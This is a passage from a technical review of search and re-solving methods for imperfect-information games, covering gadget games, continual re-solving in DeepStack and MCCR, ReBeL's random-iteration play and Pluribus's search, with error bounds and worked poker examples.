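| Estimates with gifts and random limits | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did very well with the two coarser blueprints but made the best one almost ten times as exploitable. The program could not have detected this from the search itself. The safe methods never did worse than the blueprint, but they improved the coarse blueprints much less than unsafe solving did.

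The random limits in the last row address errors in the estimates. Suppose the limits on the opponent's values for two hands are 1 and 10, and the searcher can hold those values to either 0.99 and 9.99 or 1.01 and 0. Ordinary re-solving has to choose the first option because 1.01 exceeds the first limit, although the second option is almost certainly better if the limits are only estimates. Drawing each limit from a distribution around its estimate, and showing the result only to the opponent, makes the searcher weigh a small risk against a large gain.

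Brown and Sandholm used the same tools to respond to bets that the blueprint doesn't contain, a method they call nested subgame solving. When the opponent makes such a bet, the program builds the subgame that follows and solves it with limits equal to the opponent's estimated values just before the bet. The bet should then earn the opponent no more than the bets that the blueprint already covers. The program adds the solution to the blueprint and repeats the procedure the next time the opponent makes a bet outside it. Because the limits for every possible bet come from the same blueprint, the responses to bets of 101 and 102 chips are compatible even though the program computes them in different matches.

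The test of nested solving used a game where one player could bet three quarters of the pot and the other player's blueprint lacked that bet. Treating the bet as the nearest known one was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand in ordinary no-limit hold'em. Nested solving reduced this to between 119 and 150, depending on the gadget.

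Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onwards, solving again after every later bet by the opponent. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### Gadget game sequential equilibria

Some programs did better without max-margin, although researchers had for years regarded it as strictly better than ordinary re-solving. Every max-margin solution also solves the re-solving gadget, so max-margin seemed only to remove bad solutions. Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, builds both gadgets. It uses max-margin while the opponent's best choice is always to terminate and ordinary re-solving otherwise, and it may switch several times during one search. The usual explanation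 for such choices was that the stored values were inaccurate.

Kubíček and colleagues show that max-margin can be worse than re-solving even with exact values. In the forfeit game, for example, the equilibrium strategy of half heads and half tails solves the re-solving gadget but not the max-margin gadget, whose only solution is exploitable for 1/4. The blueprint did worse against tails than against heads, and max-margin requires equal improvement on both, so the new strategy keeps the blueprint's imbalance.

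Kubíček and colleagues instead keep the re-solving gadget and choose better among its solutions. If the opponent's best choice is to terminate with every hand, nobody enters the subgame, and the searcher can play badly there without doing worse in the gadget game. In the real game, the opponent may still reach the subgame. They therefore require the opponent to take every option at the added choices with probability at least ε times a chosen prior, and take the limit of the solutions as ε shrinks to zero. They call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium. They recommend the opponent's range in the blueprint as the prior. The searcher then does as well as possible against the range that unsafe solving would assume, but only among strategies that give the opponent no more than the stored values.

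In the forfeit game, suppose the prior is half heads and half tails. The blueprint earns −1/4 on average and any strategy that never forfeits earns 1/2, so the refinement rules out forfeiting but doesn't choose between heads and tails. If the prior favours heads even slightly, the solution is to choose heads every time, which is exploitable for 1/2. In this game max-margin gives a better result, though a less flexible one.

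The prior also matters for compatibility. If the stored values in Coordinated Matching Pennies are exact, the constraints fix p and q, and the prior changes nothing. If the values are too high by d and the prior has the first player picking heads 51% of the time, searches in both states will favour tails. They return p₀ − d and q₀ − d, the worst case, which loses 2d. The refinement uses all the room the constraints leave, but the constraints still cap the loss.

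The method makes a small change to CFR. At the added choices, the solver mixes the opponent's usual regret-matching strategy with the prior, giving the prior a weight of ε, and adjusts the regrets to match. In their main experiments, Kubíček and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and kept every prior probability at or above 0.001. Each iteration takes about as long as before, but the solver may need more of them. When stopped early, the solver did no worse with the prior than without it. They also adapted the method to linear programming, which solves the gadget game directly instead of by iteration.

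They tested it in Goofspiel with five cards, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, using 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR and 20 random ones for each game. The refined solutions were never more exploitable than the ordinary ones, and in some cases they reduced exploitability by more than half. The re-solving gadget improved more than max-margin. Max-margin often did better when neither used a prior, but re-solving did better in Leduc poker when both did. Unsafe solving worked well with poor blueprints and got worse as the blueprints improved. Re-solving with the blueprint as prior did about as well as unsafe solving at its best and kept the guarantee.

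Choosing among a gadget's solutions doesn't help when its only solution is bad. If the blueprint for rock, paper, scissors always plays rock, the stored value of the opponent's scissors is −1, and only "always rock" keeps it that low. Both gadgets then return the blueprint, which loses every match to paper. The limits on the opponent's values make separate searches agree with the blueprint, but they also prevent a search from correcting the blueprint's mistakes if every correction would help the opponent somewhere else.

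## Repeated re-solving with approximate values and limited time

Re-solving with a gadget needs the opponent's values from a solution of the whole game, computed before play. Continual re-solving needs only one solve from the start of the game. After that, each search also produces the values that the next search uses as limits. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for no-limit hold'em, and Šustr and colleagues extended it in 2019 to two-player zero-sum games in general.

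### What each search passes on

Between decisions, the program stores two lists for the current public state. One is its own range. The other gives a limit on the counterfactual value of each hand the opponent could have. It doesn't store a strategy. When it has to act, it builds the gadget game from the two lists, solves it, picks an action using the probabilities for the hand it actually holds, and discards the solution. It then updates the lists:

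- After its own action, it multiplies each entry of its range by the probability that the new strategy takes this action with that hand, and rescales the result. It replaces the limits with the opponent's values after this action in the new solution.
- After a chance event, such as a new card on the table, it takes the opponent's values for that card from the last solution. It also removes the hands that the card makes impossible from its range.
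- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule holds even though a bet tells an observer something about the bettor's hand, because neither list contains an estimate of what the opponent holds. Suppose a hand is worth 5 to the opponent if they check and 3 if they bet, so its limit is 5. If the opponent bets, the program can let the value of this hand rise from 3 to 5 in the new solution. The opponent could already get 5 by checking, so they gain nothing from the change.

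This is a gift in the sense of reach subgame solving, but the program uses it only until the next chance event. When a new card comes, the program resets the limits to the last solution's values for that card, so the subgames after different cards don't each use the same gift. The program also doesn't have to treat an opponent's bet of 12,000 chips as one of 10,000 or 15,000, because under this rule the limits don't depend on the bet's size.

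In Kuhn poker the opener can act twice, so we can follow the method by hand. Suppose the first solve returns the equilibrium with γ = 1/2. The opener then bets a Jack one time in six, bets a King half the time, and always checks a Queen. If the opener checks, the program stores a range of 5/6 for the Jack, 1 for the Queen and 1/2 for the King. The responder's values are −1/4 with the Jack, 1/18 with the Queen and 7/18 with the King.

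Now the responder bets, and the program re-solves the choice between calling and folding. The limits require it to fold every Jack and call with every King. Let β be the fraction of Queens with which it calls. A bet with the Jack is worth −β/2 to the responder, which is within the limit of −1/4 only if β is at least 1/2. A bet with the King is worth (11/6 + β)/6, which is within the limit of 7/18 only if β is at most 1/2. The program therefore calls with half of its Queens, which matches the equilibrium with γ = 1/2. If the first solve had returned γ = 0, the stored lists would have led to 1/3, the correct fraction for that equilibrium.

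### One equilibrium for the whole match

Suppose every solve is exact. The first solve finds an equilibrium strategy for the whole game, although the program keeps only the two lists. Burch and colleagues proved that a strategy that combines a gadget solution in one subgame with the original strategy everywhere else is no more exploitable than the original. So after the first re-solve, some equilibrium strategy agrees with everything the program has played so far. The next re-solve takes its limits from this strategy and changes only what happens later. Repeating this argument to the end of the match shows that all the program's probabilities belong to one equilibrium strategy, even though the program never stores that strategy in full.

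Other matches lead to other branches of the game. A re-solve in one branch doesn't change the range or the limits in another, so the strategies from all branches also fit together, provided the first solve returns the same result in every match. DeepStack meets this condition because its computation involves no random sampling. It also solves for every hand it could hold in the public state, so its actual cards don't influence which solution it finds. It therefore achieves strong global consistency, meaning that all its answers in all matches belong to one strategy.

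If the first solve is random, the program can play a different equilibrium in each match. This does no harm in Coordinated Matching Pennies because the program fixes its pair (p₀, q₀) before the flip, as it would with one random seed per match.

### Stopping the search early

Exact re-solving is practical only near the end of a large game. Chess programs handle the same difficulty by stopping the search after some number of moves and estimating the value of each position there with a single number. A fixed number doesn't work in poker, because the value of a public state depends on the players' ranges, which change in every iteration of CFR.

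DeepStack uses neural networks that take the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges as input and estimate the counterfactual value of every hand for both players. In each CFR iteration, DeepStack runs a network on the current ranges at every state where the search stops, and uses the estimates instead of solving the rest of the game. Limiting the search to four actions in this way reduces the game from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17.

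Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards. They generated 10 million random situations after the fourth public card, solved them, and trained a network on the results. They then used this network to solve a million situations after the third public card and trained another network on those. They also randomized the ranges in the training situations, because during a search CFR tries many ranges that no good player would have.

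### Several correct values for the same state

A public state can have more than one correct set of values even when the ranges are fixed. In the rock, paper, scissors example from Schmid, every strategy of the second player is optimal when the first player chooses each move equally often. If the second player always plays rock, the first player's rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −1. If the second player always plays paper, they are worth −1, 0 and 1. The average is 0 in both cases, so the game's value is the same even though the values of the information states differ.

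Suppose a search of Coordinated Matching Pennies stops just after the flip, and a network supplies the first player's values at s1 and s2. If the first player picks heads half the time, any p is correct at s1, so the value of heads there can be anything from −1/2 to 1/2. The network might return 1/2 for heads and −1/2 for tails in both states. Each answer is correct separately, but no optimal strategy of the second player can produce both, because heads would then be worth 1 in total instead of 0.

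The iterations correct this as they do in CFR-D. DeepStack passes on the opponent's values averaged over the iterations, and these averages move towards a set that one strategy can produce. The error bound by Moravčík and colleagues therefore requires a network's values to be close to those of some equilibrium of the subgame, but it doesn't matter which one.

The values can also jump when the range changes slightly. If the first player picks heads 51% of the time, the second player should always play tails at s1, so heads is worth −1/2 and tails 1/2. At 49%, these values swap. A network that smooths out the jump might return 0 for both at 51%. Those values are correct if the second player plays heads half the time, which earns only 0.02 less than always playing tails when play reaches s1. But each value is 1/2 away from the only exact solution, so the total error in the bound is 1.

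Schmid proves that a strategy that is optimal for one set of ranges stays nearly optimal when the ranges change slightly. A network's values can therefore be far from every exact solution and still match a good strategy, so its error on test situations can overstate its real error. Moravčík and colleagues note that their networks may have accurately modelled a different equilibrium from the one in the test data.

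### How the errors add up

Šustr and colleagues bound the program's exploitability by a sum of two kinds of error:

- The re-solving error is how exploitable the new strategy is within its gadget game. It shrinks if the search runs longer.
- The value error is the difference between the limits that a search passes on and what the opponent could really get, added over the opponent's information states at the next re-solve.

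The errors add up because each re-solve starts from a strategy that is already somewhat exploitable. It can add its own error to that total but doesn't multiply it. With four re-solves and every error equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.08:

| Step | Value error | Re-solving error | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solve | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| Re-solve 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Re-solve 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
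| Re-solve 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Re-solve 4 | | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The last re-solve has no value error because no search follows it. If the first solve is only approximate, its exploitability is added to the total, as in the proof of a later theorem by Šustr and colleagues. An exploitability of 0.01 would raise the total to 0.09.

Value limits that are too low let the strategy drift as far as limits that are too high by the same amount. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, if the limits are too high by d, the re-solve at s1 can return any p within d of p₀. If they are too low by d, no p satisfies both limits, so the solver minimizes the total amount by which p exceeds them. That total is the same for every p within d of p₀, so the solver can again return any of them.

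The proof covers the re-solves in a single match, but over many matches an opponent can gain from the errors in every branch. Suppose the visible flip has 1,000 results, and the limits for heads and tails are too high by 0.0001 in each state. A re-solve in one state can then raise the program's chance of heads by 0.05, which alone loses 0.0001 per match. If the re-solves in all 1,000 states do this, the program loses 0.1 per match. The total error is therefore the sum over all the subgames that chance could lead to. Equivalently, one can measure each subgame's error as if play were certain to get there, and then average. If the errors of 0.01 are in these units, their total of 0.08 is an upper bound on the program's average loss over many matches.

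For a program with a value network, Moravčík and colleagues put the bound in terms of the number of CFR iterations T and the network's error ε. After d re-solves, the exploitability is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

where k and j are constants that depend on the game. For four re-solves this is 5k/√T + 9jε. Quadrupling T halves the first part but leaves the second unchanged, so longer searches eventually stop helping.

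Schmid tested this in Leduc poker with searches that looked only one step ahead. He estimated the values at the depth limit with 10, 20 or 40 iterations of CFR instead of a network. Exploitability fell as the search ran longer, then leveled off. It leveled off at a lower value when the estimates used more CFR iterations.

### DeepStack's shortcuts

To play at human speed, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting everything in its searches. This reduced each search to about 10^7 decision points, which a single graphics card could solve in under five seconds, but it means the bound no longer holds. Some decisions in a match still have to be compatible with values from a game with fewer bets than the real one.

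The bound also requires the limits to equal the values of the opponent's best replies. DeepStack instead used the opponent's values from its own solution, which are a little lower because the opponent's strategy in that solution isn't quite a best reply. In tests on smaller games, this generally made the program less exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that each inexact solve gives the opponent slightly too much, and the lower limits offset this.

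DeepStack took another shortcut because a solver may need many iterations to find which hands the opponent should bring into the subgame. At its first action in each betting round, it started from the opponent range estimated in its last search. If the opponent had already acted in the round, DeepStack mixed this estimate with equal probabilities for all hands and kept the opponent's option to terminate, which preserves the guarantee. If DeepStack acted first, it forced the opponent into the subgame with the estimated range 90% of the time. Forcing the opponent in is faster, but it loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong, for the same reason that unsafe solving does.

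Despite these shortcuts, DeepStack beat professional players. In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against it, and it won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Eleven of them finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and the margin was statistically significant for ten. The simple attack that won multiple big blinds per hand from older programs lost to DeepStack by at least 383 thousandths of a big blind per hand in each of four settings. This doesn't prove that DeepStack was hard to exploit, because the attack can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out.

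### Sampling instead of a value network

Generating just one set of training examples for DeepStack's main networks took more than 175 years of processor time. Monte Carlo continual resolving (MCCR), a 2019 program by Šustr and colleagues, uses no networks and instead solves each gadget game to the end with outcome sampling. Unlike Online Outcome Sampling, MCCR starts its samples at the current public state, which makes them shorter and lets it delete the parts of the game that are no longer reachable.

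The change from poker to other games also required new rules. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players don't see each other's marks, and a player who tries an occupied square must try again. The program may therefore move several times within one public state. It searches only the first time and then keeps playing from the strategy it computed, so its moves there can't come from incompatible strategies.

Šustr and colleagues prove that MCCR's exploitability goes to zero as the number of samples grows. If the first solve uses T₀ samples and each of N re-solves uses T samples, the bound is proportional to

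2/√T₀ + (2N − 1)/√T.

For four re-solves with T₀ = T, this equals 9/√T. Halving it takes four times as many samples in every search, so a program that searches for one second per move would need four seconds. Quadrupling the samples in only the first solve reduces 9/√T to 8/√T.

The bound is much too loose to predict how well the program will play. In Kuhn poker, the opener needs at most two re-solves. With 100,000 samples per search, the bound is more than 8 chips per hand at about 97% confidence, though neither player can lose more than 2 chips. The bound does show that the errors vanish and how fast they do so at worst.

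The proof also assumes that each search returns the exact counterfactual values of its final average strategy. Computing these would require going through the whole remaining game, so MCCR estimates them from its samples. The arithmetic average of the values from all iterations can be a wrong estimate, however many iterations there are. Suppose a player gets 1 if both players go right and 0 otherwise. If both go right in one iteration and left in the next, the values are 1 and 0, which average to 1/2. But in the average strategy each player goes right half the time, so both go right only a quarter of the time, and the correct value is 1/4.

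MCCR therefore weights each iteration's value by the probability that the strategies of that iteration lead to the state. Šustr and colleagues compared the two methods in a version of rock, paper, scissors in which one result is worth 100 instead of 1. This game has only one equilibrium, so the correct values are known. The weighted averages approached these values, while the arithmetic averages eventually started to move away from them. The weighted averages were also more accurate in the small versions of the other test games.

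However, no such weighting works in every game. Šustr and colleagues construct two sequences of strategies that agree up to a certain state and have the same values there in every iteration, but whose average strategies have different values there, about 0.58 and 0.77. Any weights that depend only on earlier play give the same estimate for both sequences, so at least one estimate is wrong. Šustr and colleagues also derive an estimate that is correct on average, but it varies too much between runs to be practical.

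### When the values settle

A search of 100,000 samples, the typical budget per move in these experiments, usually ends with a strategy that is still quite exploitable. MCCR can work anyway if the opponent's values are already close to those of a good strategy. Brown and Sandholm, using estimated values as limits, found that small models of poker have this property.

To test this, Šustr and colleagues ran the solver from the start of each game with 100 random seeds. They recorded the opponent's values at the public states where the program would act for the second time, because the first re-solve uses these values as limits. They measured how far the values were from their final level after 10 million samples, but couldn't measure the distance to the correct values because the solver might converge to any of several equilibria.

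In Liar's Dice and a small poker game, the values settled long before the strategy became hard to exploit. In the larger games, Goofspiel and phantom tic-tac-toe, the values were still drifting slowly. Consistent with this, MCCR's exploitability fell faster than that of Online Outcome Sampling where MCCR's value estimates were good, and more slowly where they were poor.

The experiment compares each run only with its own end point, so it doesn't rule out that runs with different seeds settle at different values. This is acceptable for continual re-solving, because all the limits in a match come from one run. But the values must settle before the program passes them on, because otherwise the limits describe a strategy that the solver hasn't reached and may never reach.

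MCCR can also keep its regrets from the previous search, although the theory covers only the version that resets them. In Online Outcome Sampling, old regrets could lead searches in s1 and s2 to different equilibria. In MCCR, the limits restrict which strategies a search can produce, so old regrets can affect compatibility only to the extent that the limits contain errors.

### A search tree that grows

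DeepStack looks ahead to a fixed depth, usually the end of the betting round. Other games have no such natural stopping point, and in many of them it is better to look far ahead along a few promising lines. The algorithm in *Student of Games* combines continual re-solving with a tree that grows during the search. It alternates between two phases:

1. It runs CFR on the current tree and uses a network to estimate the values at its edge.
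2. It plays simulated games from the current public state. When a simulation leaves the tree, the algorithm adds the new public state to it.

The simulations choose actions using an equal mix of CFR's average strategy and a rule from the Go program AlphaGo, which weighs estimated values, the network's suggestions and the number of earlier visits. At each new state in chess and Go, the algorithm adds only the most promising next move, because one good move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds every next move, because the equilibrium may mix several.

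With a growing tree, the opponent may lead play to a public state that the last search never added, so the program has no limits for re-solving there. The program then goes back to the nearest earlier public state in the old tree, where it does have limits. It builds the path from there to the current state and grows the tree only below the current state. The current decision is therefore not always at the top of the gadget game.

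After one initial solve and D re-solves, the exploitability is at most

(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T)).

Here ε is the error of the network's values, F is the largest number of public states at the edge of the tree, and N is the largest number of a player's information states inside it. U is the largest difference in value between any two strategies, A is the largest number of actions, and T is the number of iterations. The factor in front is 22 with four re-solves and 42 with eight, so the bound grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game. The definition of ε allows for values that come from approximate equilibria, which avoids the problem with jumps described above.

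A larger tree increases both F and N, which loosens the bound. If N grows as fast as T, the second term rises with √T instead of falling, so the guarantee improves only once the tree grows slowly or has covered the rest of the game. Each iteration also goes through the whole growing tree, so four times as many iterations can require sixteen times as many visits to public states.

*Student of Games* reports exploitability in Leduc poker and on a small map of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly invisible player. Each measurement used strategies from 50 random seeds. Exploitability fell with more network training, and with more search simulations using the same network. On the full map, the paper's program won 55% of its games against the strongest earlier program, even when that program used 10 million simulations per move and *Student of Games* used 400. In no-limit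 hold'em, it beat Slumbot, then the best openly available program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Searches must also be compatible during training, because the algorithm learns from games against itself and searches at every move. If the searches in one game followed different equilibria, the results would come from a bad combined strategy, and the network would learn that strategy's values. *Student of Games* therefore uses the same re-solving in training as in play.

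### Re-solving inside a learned model

All these programs need the rules of the game and go through every information state in the current public state. That is manageable in hold'em, but some games have far too many information states. In Goofspiel with hidden bids, the players learn only who won each round, so the number of possible hands keeps growing. LAMIR, the algorithm in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025), replaces the real game with a smaller one that neural networks learn from recorded play.

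LAMIR represents each public state by at most L abstract information states per player, and assigns every real information state to one of them, grouping those with, for example, the same legal actions or similar strategies. A network predicts what follows each pair of actions, including the payoff and whether the game ends. During play, LAMIR runs continual re-solving in this learned game, using a gadget and limits from the previous search. At the depth limit, each player chooses among several variants of a strategy from training, and another network estimates the value of each combination.

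Kubíček and Lisý compared LAMIR with Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), which trains a strategy that is played without search. They used large versions of Goofspiel, in which some public states are consistent with more than 10^18 situations. LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of its matches, depending on the number of cards and how it grouped information states. An earlier program that searched only when the remaining game was small enough won just 52% against RNaD in 13-card Goofspiel, probably because it could hardly ever search.

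In five-card Goofspiel, no public state has more than 30 information states, so Kubíček and Lisý could give each information state its own abstract state. LAMIR was then less exploitable than RNaD with the same amount of training. It was still somewhat exploitable, mainly because the network predicted payoffs imperfectly.

The limits keep successive searches compatible within the learned game, but the real game may differ from it, and the additive bound has no term for that difference. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, a network that learned the wrong odds for the flip could do the same damage as the lopsided samples described earlier, even if all the searches were compatible.

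LAMIR isn't meant for games with chance events like this flip, because its model doesn't represent them. When L is small, merging information states can also make a player in the learned game forget something they knew earlier, and CFR's convergence proof requires players to remember everything. The proof extends to some games with limited forgetting, including the learned versions of Goofspiel. Kubíček and Lisý have no such guarantee for Stratego, Battleship or chess with hidden pieces, so even a long search might not reach an equilibrium of the learned game.

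## Agreement without a gadget game: ReBeL and Pluribus

Continual re-solving keeps its searches compatible by limiting what each of the opponent's hands can earn. Two poker programs that came after DeepStack don't use such limits: Pluribus (2019), which plays six-player no-limit hold'em, and ReBeL (2020), which plays the two-player game. Only ReBeL's method comes with a proof, which covers two-player zero-sum games.

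### Public belief states

ReBeL starts each search from a public belief state, which is a public state together with both players' ranges. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players can't see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each card (156 probabilities in all), and a referee who can see the cards picks the action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card for both players. Neither player knows anything that the other doesn't, so the second version is a game of perfect information, and its positions are public belief states.

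In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, suppose the flip leads to s1 and the first player picked heads with probability h. The second player should answer tails if h is above 1/2 and heads if it is below, so the state is worth |2h − 1| to the second player. Without h, s1 has no single value. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this is why a value network needs both players' ranges as input.

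If a program searches the second version as if it were chess, the values it finds carry over to the original game, but the strategies may not. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that an equilibrium of the public version can give a strategy that is as exploitable as possible in the original. In the public version of Coordinated Matching Pennies, the first player announces h before the second player moves. If h is 1/2, the second player can always answer heads and lose nothing, because the first player can no longer change h. In the original game, as shown earlier, always answering heads can lose every match.

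### Playing from one random iteration

ReBeL's search is CFR-D with a value network in place of the subgame solutions. It extends to the end of the current betting round. The program then does the following:

1. It draws one of the solver's iterations at random.
2. It plays that iteration's strategy, instead of the average strategy, until the end of the part it searched.
3. It computes the ranges that both players would have if both had followed that iteration's strategies, and starts the next search from these ranges.

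CFR's average strategy is a mixture of the strategies from all iterations. If the program draws one iteration and plays that iteration's strategy for the whole game, every sequence of actions has the same probability as under the average strategy. An opponent who doesn't know which iteration was drawn therefore faces the average strategy. The opponent may infer something about the draw from the program's moves, but learns no more than it would from the average strategy's moves.

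The two CFR-D iterations described earlier for Coordinated Matching Pennies show how this works. In the first, the first player picks heads half the time and the second player's subgame solutions are heads in both s1 and s2. In the second, the first player always picks heads and both solutions are tails. A program that draws the first iteration plays (1, 1), and one that draws the second plays (0, 0). Either strategy loses 1 per match to an opponent who exploits it. But if both draws are equally likely, the average strategy is (1/2, 1/2), which loses nothing in expectation.

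This works even if the beliefs are false. After the second draw, the program acts as if the first player always picks heads, whatever the real first player does. The guarantee covers only the program's own average strategy, which the solver and the draw determine. Unlike a gadget, which makes each search's result safe, ReBeL makes its results safe only on average.

ReBeL can be sound without meeting even the weakest of the three consistency conditions. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. The only equilibrium strategy is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. ReBeL may draw an iteration that always plays rock, which is not an equilibrium strategy, as long as it does so in 40% of matches.

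Brown and colleagues prove that the method plays an ε-equilibrium in expectation, with ε at most C₁δ + C₂/√T. Here δ is the network's largest error, T is the number of CFR iterations per search, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. The printed theorem has δC₂/√T as the second term, but this seems to be a mistake. Their proof gives the term without δ, and the printed version would imply that, with a perfect network, a single-iteration search is exact.

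A random draw can also pick one of the first iterations, when the strategies are still poor. Linear CFR, the variant ReBeL uses, weights iteration t in proportion to t, and the program draws iterations with the same weights. In a search of 100 iterations, it picks the first one about once in 5,000 searches, instead of once in 100 with equal weights.

### How the random draw can go wrong

If the first player learns the draw before choosing, they can pick heads after the first draw and tails after the second, and win every match. The proof therefore assumes that the opponent knows the algorithm but not its random numbers. ReBeL stored its solutions for the first betting round and reused them in later hands. A program that does this must still draw a new iteration for each hand, because an opponent could learn a stored draw by watching it play.

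The program also has to take its beliefs from the iteration it drew. If it used the solver's average instead, the first player's chance of heads in the example would be 3/4. The next search would then always return tails, and the program would lose every match to a first player who picks tails. More iterations don't remove this danger. In the rock, paper, scissors game, Brown and colleagues consider a solver that comes very close to equilibrium, with 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper. The best response is to always play paper, which loses two points per match to scissors.

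When the program moves twice, its beliefs must also match its own earlier play. In the game where two yeses mean heads, suppose one iteration's strategy gives yes probability 1 at the first move and 1/2 at the second, while another's gives it 1/2 and then 1. If the program follows the first iteration at its first move but searches with the second iteration's beliefs at the next, it says yes both times and always plays heads.

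A search can start from the right beliefs and still return an incompatible strategy. After the first draw in Coordinated Matching Pennies, the program's belief is that h is 1/2, so heads and tails are both correct. If the later search returns tails, the program plays tails after either draw. But its play has to match the solution whose values the network supplied during the first search. Brown and colleagues' proof relies on a deterministic algorithm, which always returns the same result for the same public belief state.

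According to Sokota and colleagues, a program using this approach must use as many iterations in play as it did in training, and must follow the drawn strategy to the end of the part it searched. So it can't use spare time to run more iterations, or search again at its next decision. DeepStack can do both, because its limits hold however it finds the next solution.

### ReBeL in practice

Brown and colleagues tested the method in Liar's Dice by averaging the strategies from 1,024 playthroughs. With one six-sided die per player, the exploitability was at most 0.024. CFR reached 0.002 when run on the whole game for as many iterations as the method used in each search. In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Kim had lost the least of Libratus's four opponents.

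The proof doesn't cover the version that played Kim, which computed the values at the edge of its searches from the average strategy's ranges. Brown and colleagues have not proved this shortcut sound. The program lost to BabyTartanian8, a former champion program, by 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand with plain CFR-D, but beat it by 9 with the shortcut.

Later programs used beliefs more often than they used the random draw. *Student of Games* also searches from public belief states, but uses a gadget to keep its searches compatible. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego that samples possible positions from a belief network, then makes a single cautious update to its strategy before each move.

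### Pluribus searches from the start of the betting round

Pluribus plays mostly from a blueprint in the first betting round and searches in all later rounds. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that each search computes a strategy for every hand Pluribus could hold, and the program then plays the strategy for its actual hand. If a player bet only with the best possible hand, the others would know to fold to every bet. Within one search, the strategies for different hands come from the same solution.

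At the start of each betting round, Pluribus updates every player's range with Bayes' rule, assuming that everyone followed the strategy from its latest search, or the blueprint if it has not searched yet. This is unsafe solving. But when Pluribus searches again later in the same round, it starts from the beginning of the round rather than from the current decision, so the search includes the opponents' earlier choices in that round and allows for the possibility that they played differently.

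Kuhn poker shows why this helps. An unsafe search that starts after the opener's bet can have the responder call with any fraction of the Queens. If the search starts before the bet, it includes the opener's decision, and a responder who always folds the Queen gives the opener a reason to bluff with every Jack. The responder's only equilibrium strategy is then to call with a third of the Queens.

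Starting the search at the beginning of the round doesn't help with choices made in earlier rounds. The flip in Coordinated Matching Pennies works like a new card between rounds, so Pluribus's method would start its search after the flip, with the first player's h already fixed. If h is 1/2, separate searches in s1 and s2 could both return heads. Brown and Sandholm (2019) rely on experiments here, reporting in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that unsafe solving typically gives low exploitability when the search begins after a chance event with many outcomes. One possible reason is that errors after different cards partly cancel. But in their 2017 tests, unsafe solving made the best blueprint much more exploitable.

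### Frozen choices

Going back to the start of the round creates a new conflict. Suppose two actions, A and B, lead to identical continuations, and Pluribus plays A after its first search. An opponent then bets an amount that the search didn't include, so Pluribus adds the bet and searches again from the start of the round. The new solution may always choose B. Its strategy after A could then be nonsense, because Pluribus never plays A in that solution.

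Pluribus freezes only its own action probabilities at the decisions it has already made in the round, and only for the hand it actually holds. The search can still change the opponents' choices and Pluribus's choices for its other hands. If Brown and Sandholm had frozen everything before the current decision, the search would no longer allow for opponents who had changed their strategies. When the round ends, the next search starts after it and treats all earlier play as fixed.

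The frozen choices keep Pluribus's strategy for its real hand consistent with its earlier actions, but they don't keep its strategies for different hands consistent with each other. Suppose a program with these rules plays the opener in Kuhn poker, and its first search returns the equilibrium with γ = 0, which checks every card. The responder bets 1.01 chips, and the new search returns a strategy close to the equilibrium with γ = 1. That strategy also checks the Queen, so a program holding the Queen can follow it without contradicting its frozen check, and it calls two times out of three. The program therefore never bets but calls with two thirds of its Queens, which guarantees only about −2/18 of a chip per hand instead of the equilibrium's −1/18.

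Freezing the first move for all three cards would prevent this, because the best follow-up to checking with every card is to call with the Queen a third of the time. This is an example of the problem Šustr and colleagues warn about, choosing a strategy based on private information.

Pluribus also plays the strategy of the solver's final iteration, because the average contains some poor actions from early iterations. But it updates the ranges from the average, so its beliefs and its play come from different strategies. In the example with two iterations, a program that always used the last one would only play tails. Brown and Sandholm accept that playing the final iteration could make Pluribus more exploitable, but consider that iteration too unpredictable for anyone to take advantage of it. Obscuro similarly limits its randomness by choosing among at most the three most probable actions in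 its strategy, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

### Why six players leave no equilibrium guarantee

Unsafe solving has no guarantee even with two players. With six players, safe search wouldn't have a guarantee either, because an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player chooses a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. With three players, every equilibrium spaces them 120 degrees apart, and any rotation of an equilibrium is also an equilibrium. Suppose the first player follows the equilibrium with points at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the third follows the same one rotated by 120 degrees. The third player's point moves from 240 to 360 degrees, the same place as the first player's, even though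 both followed an equilibrium exactly.

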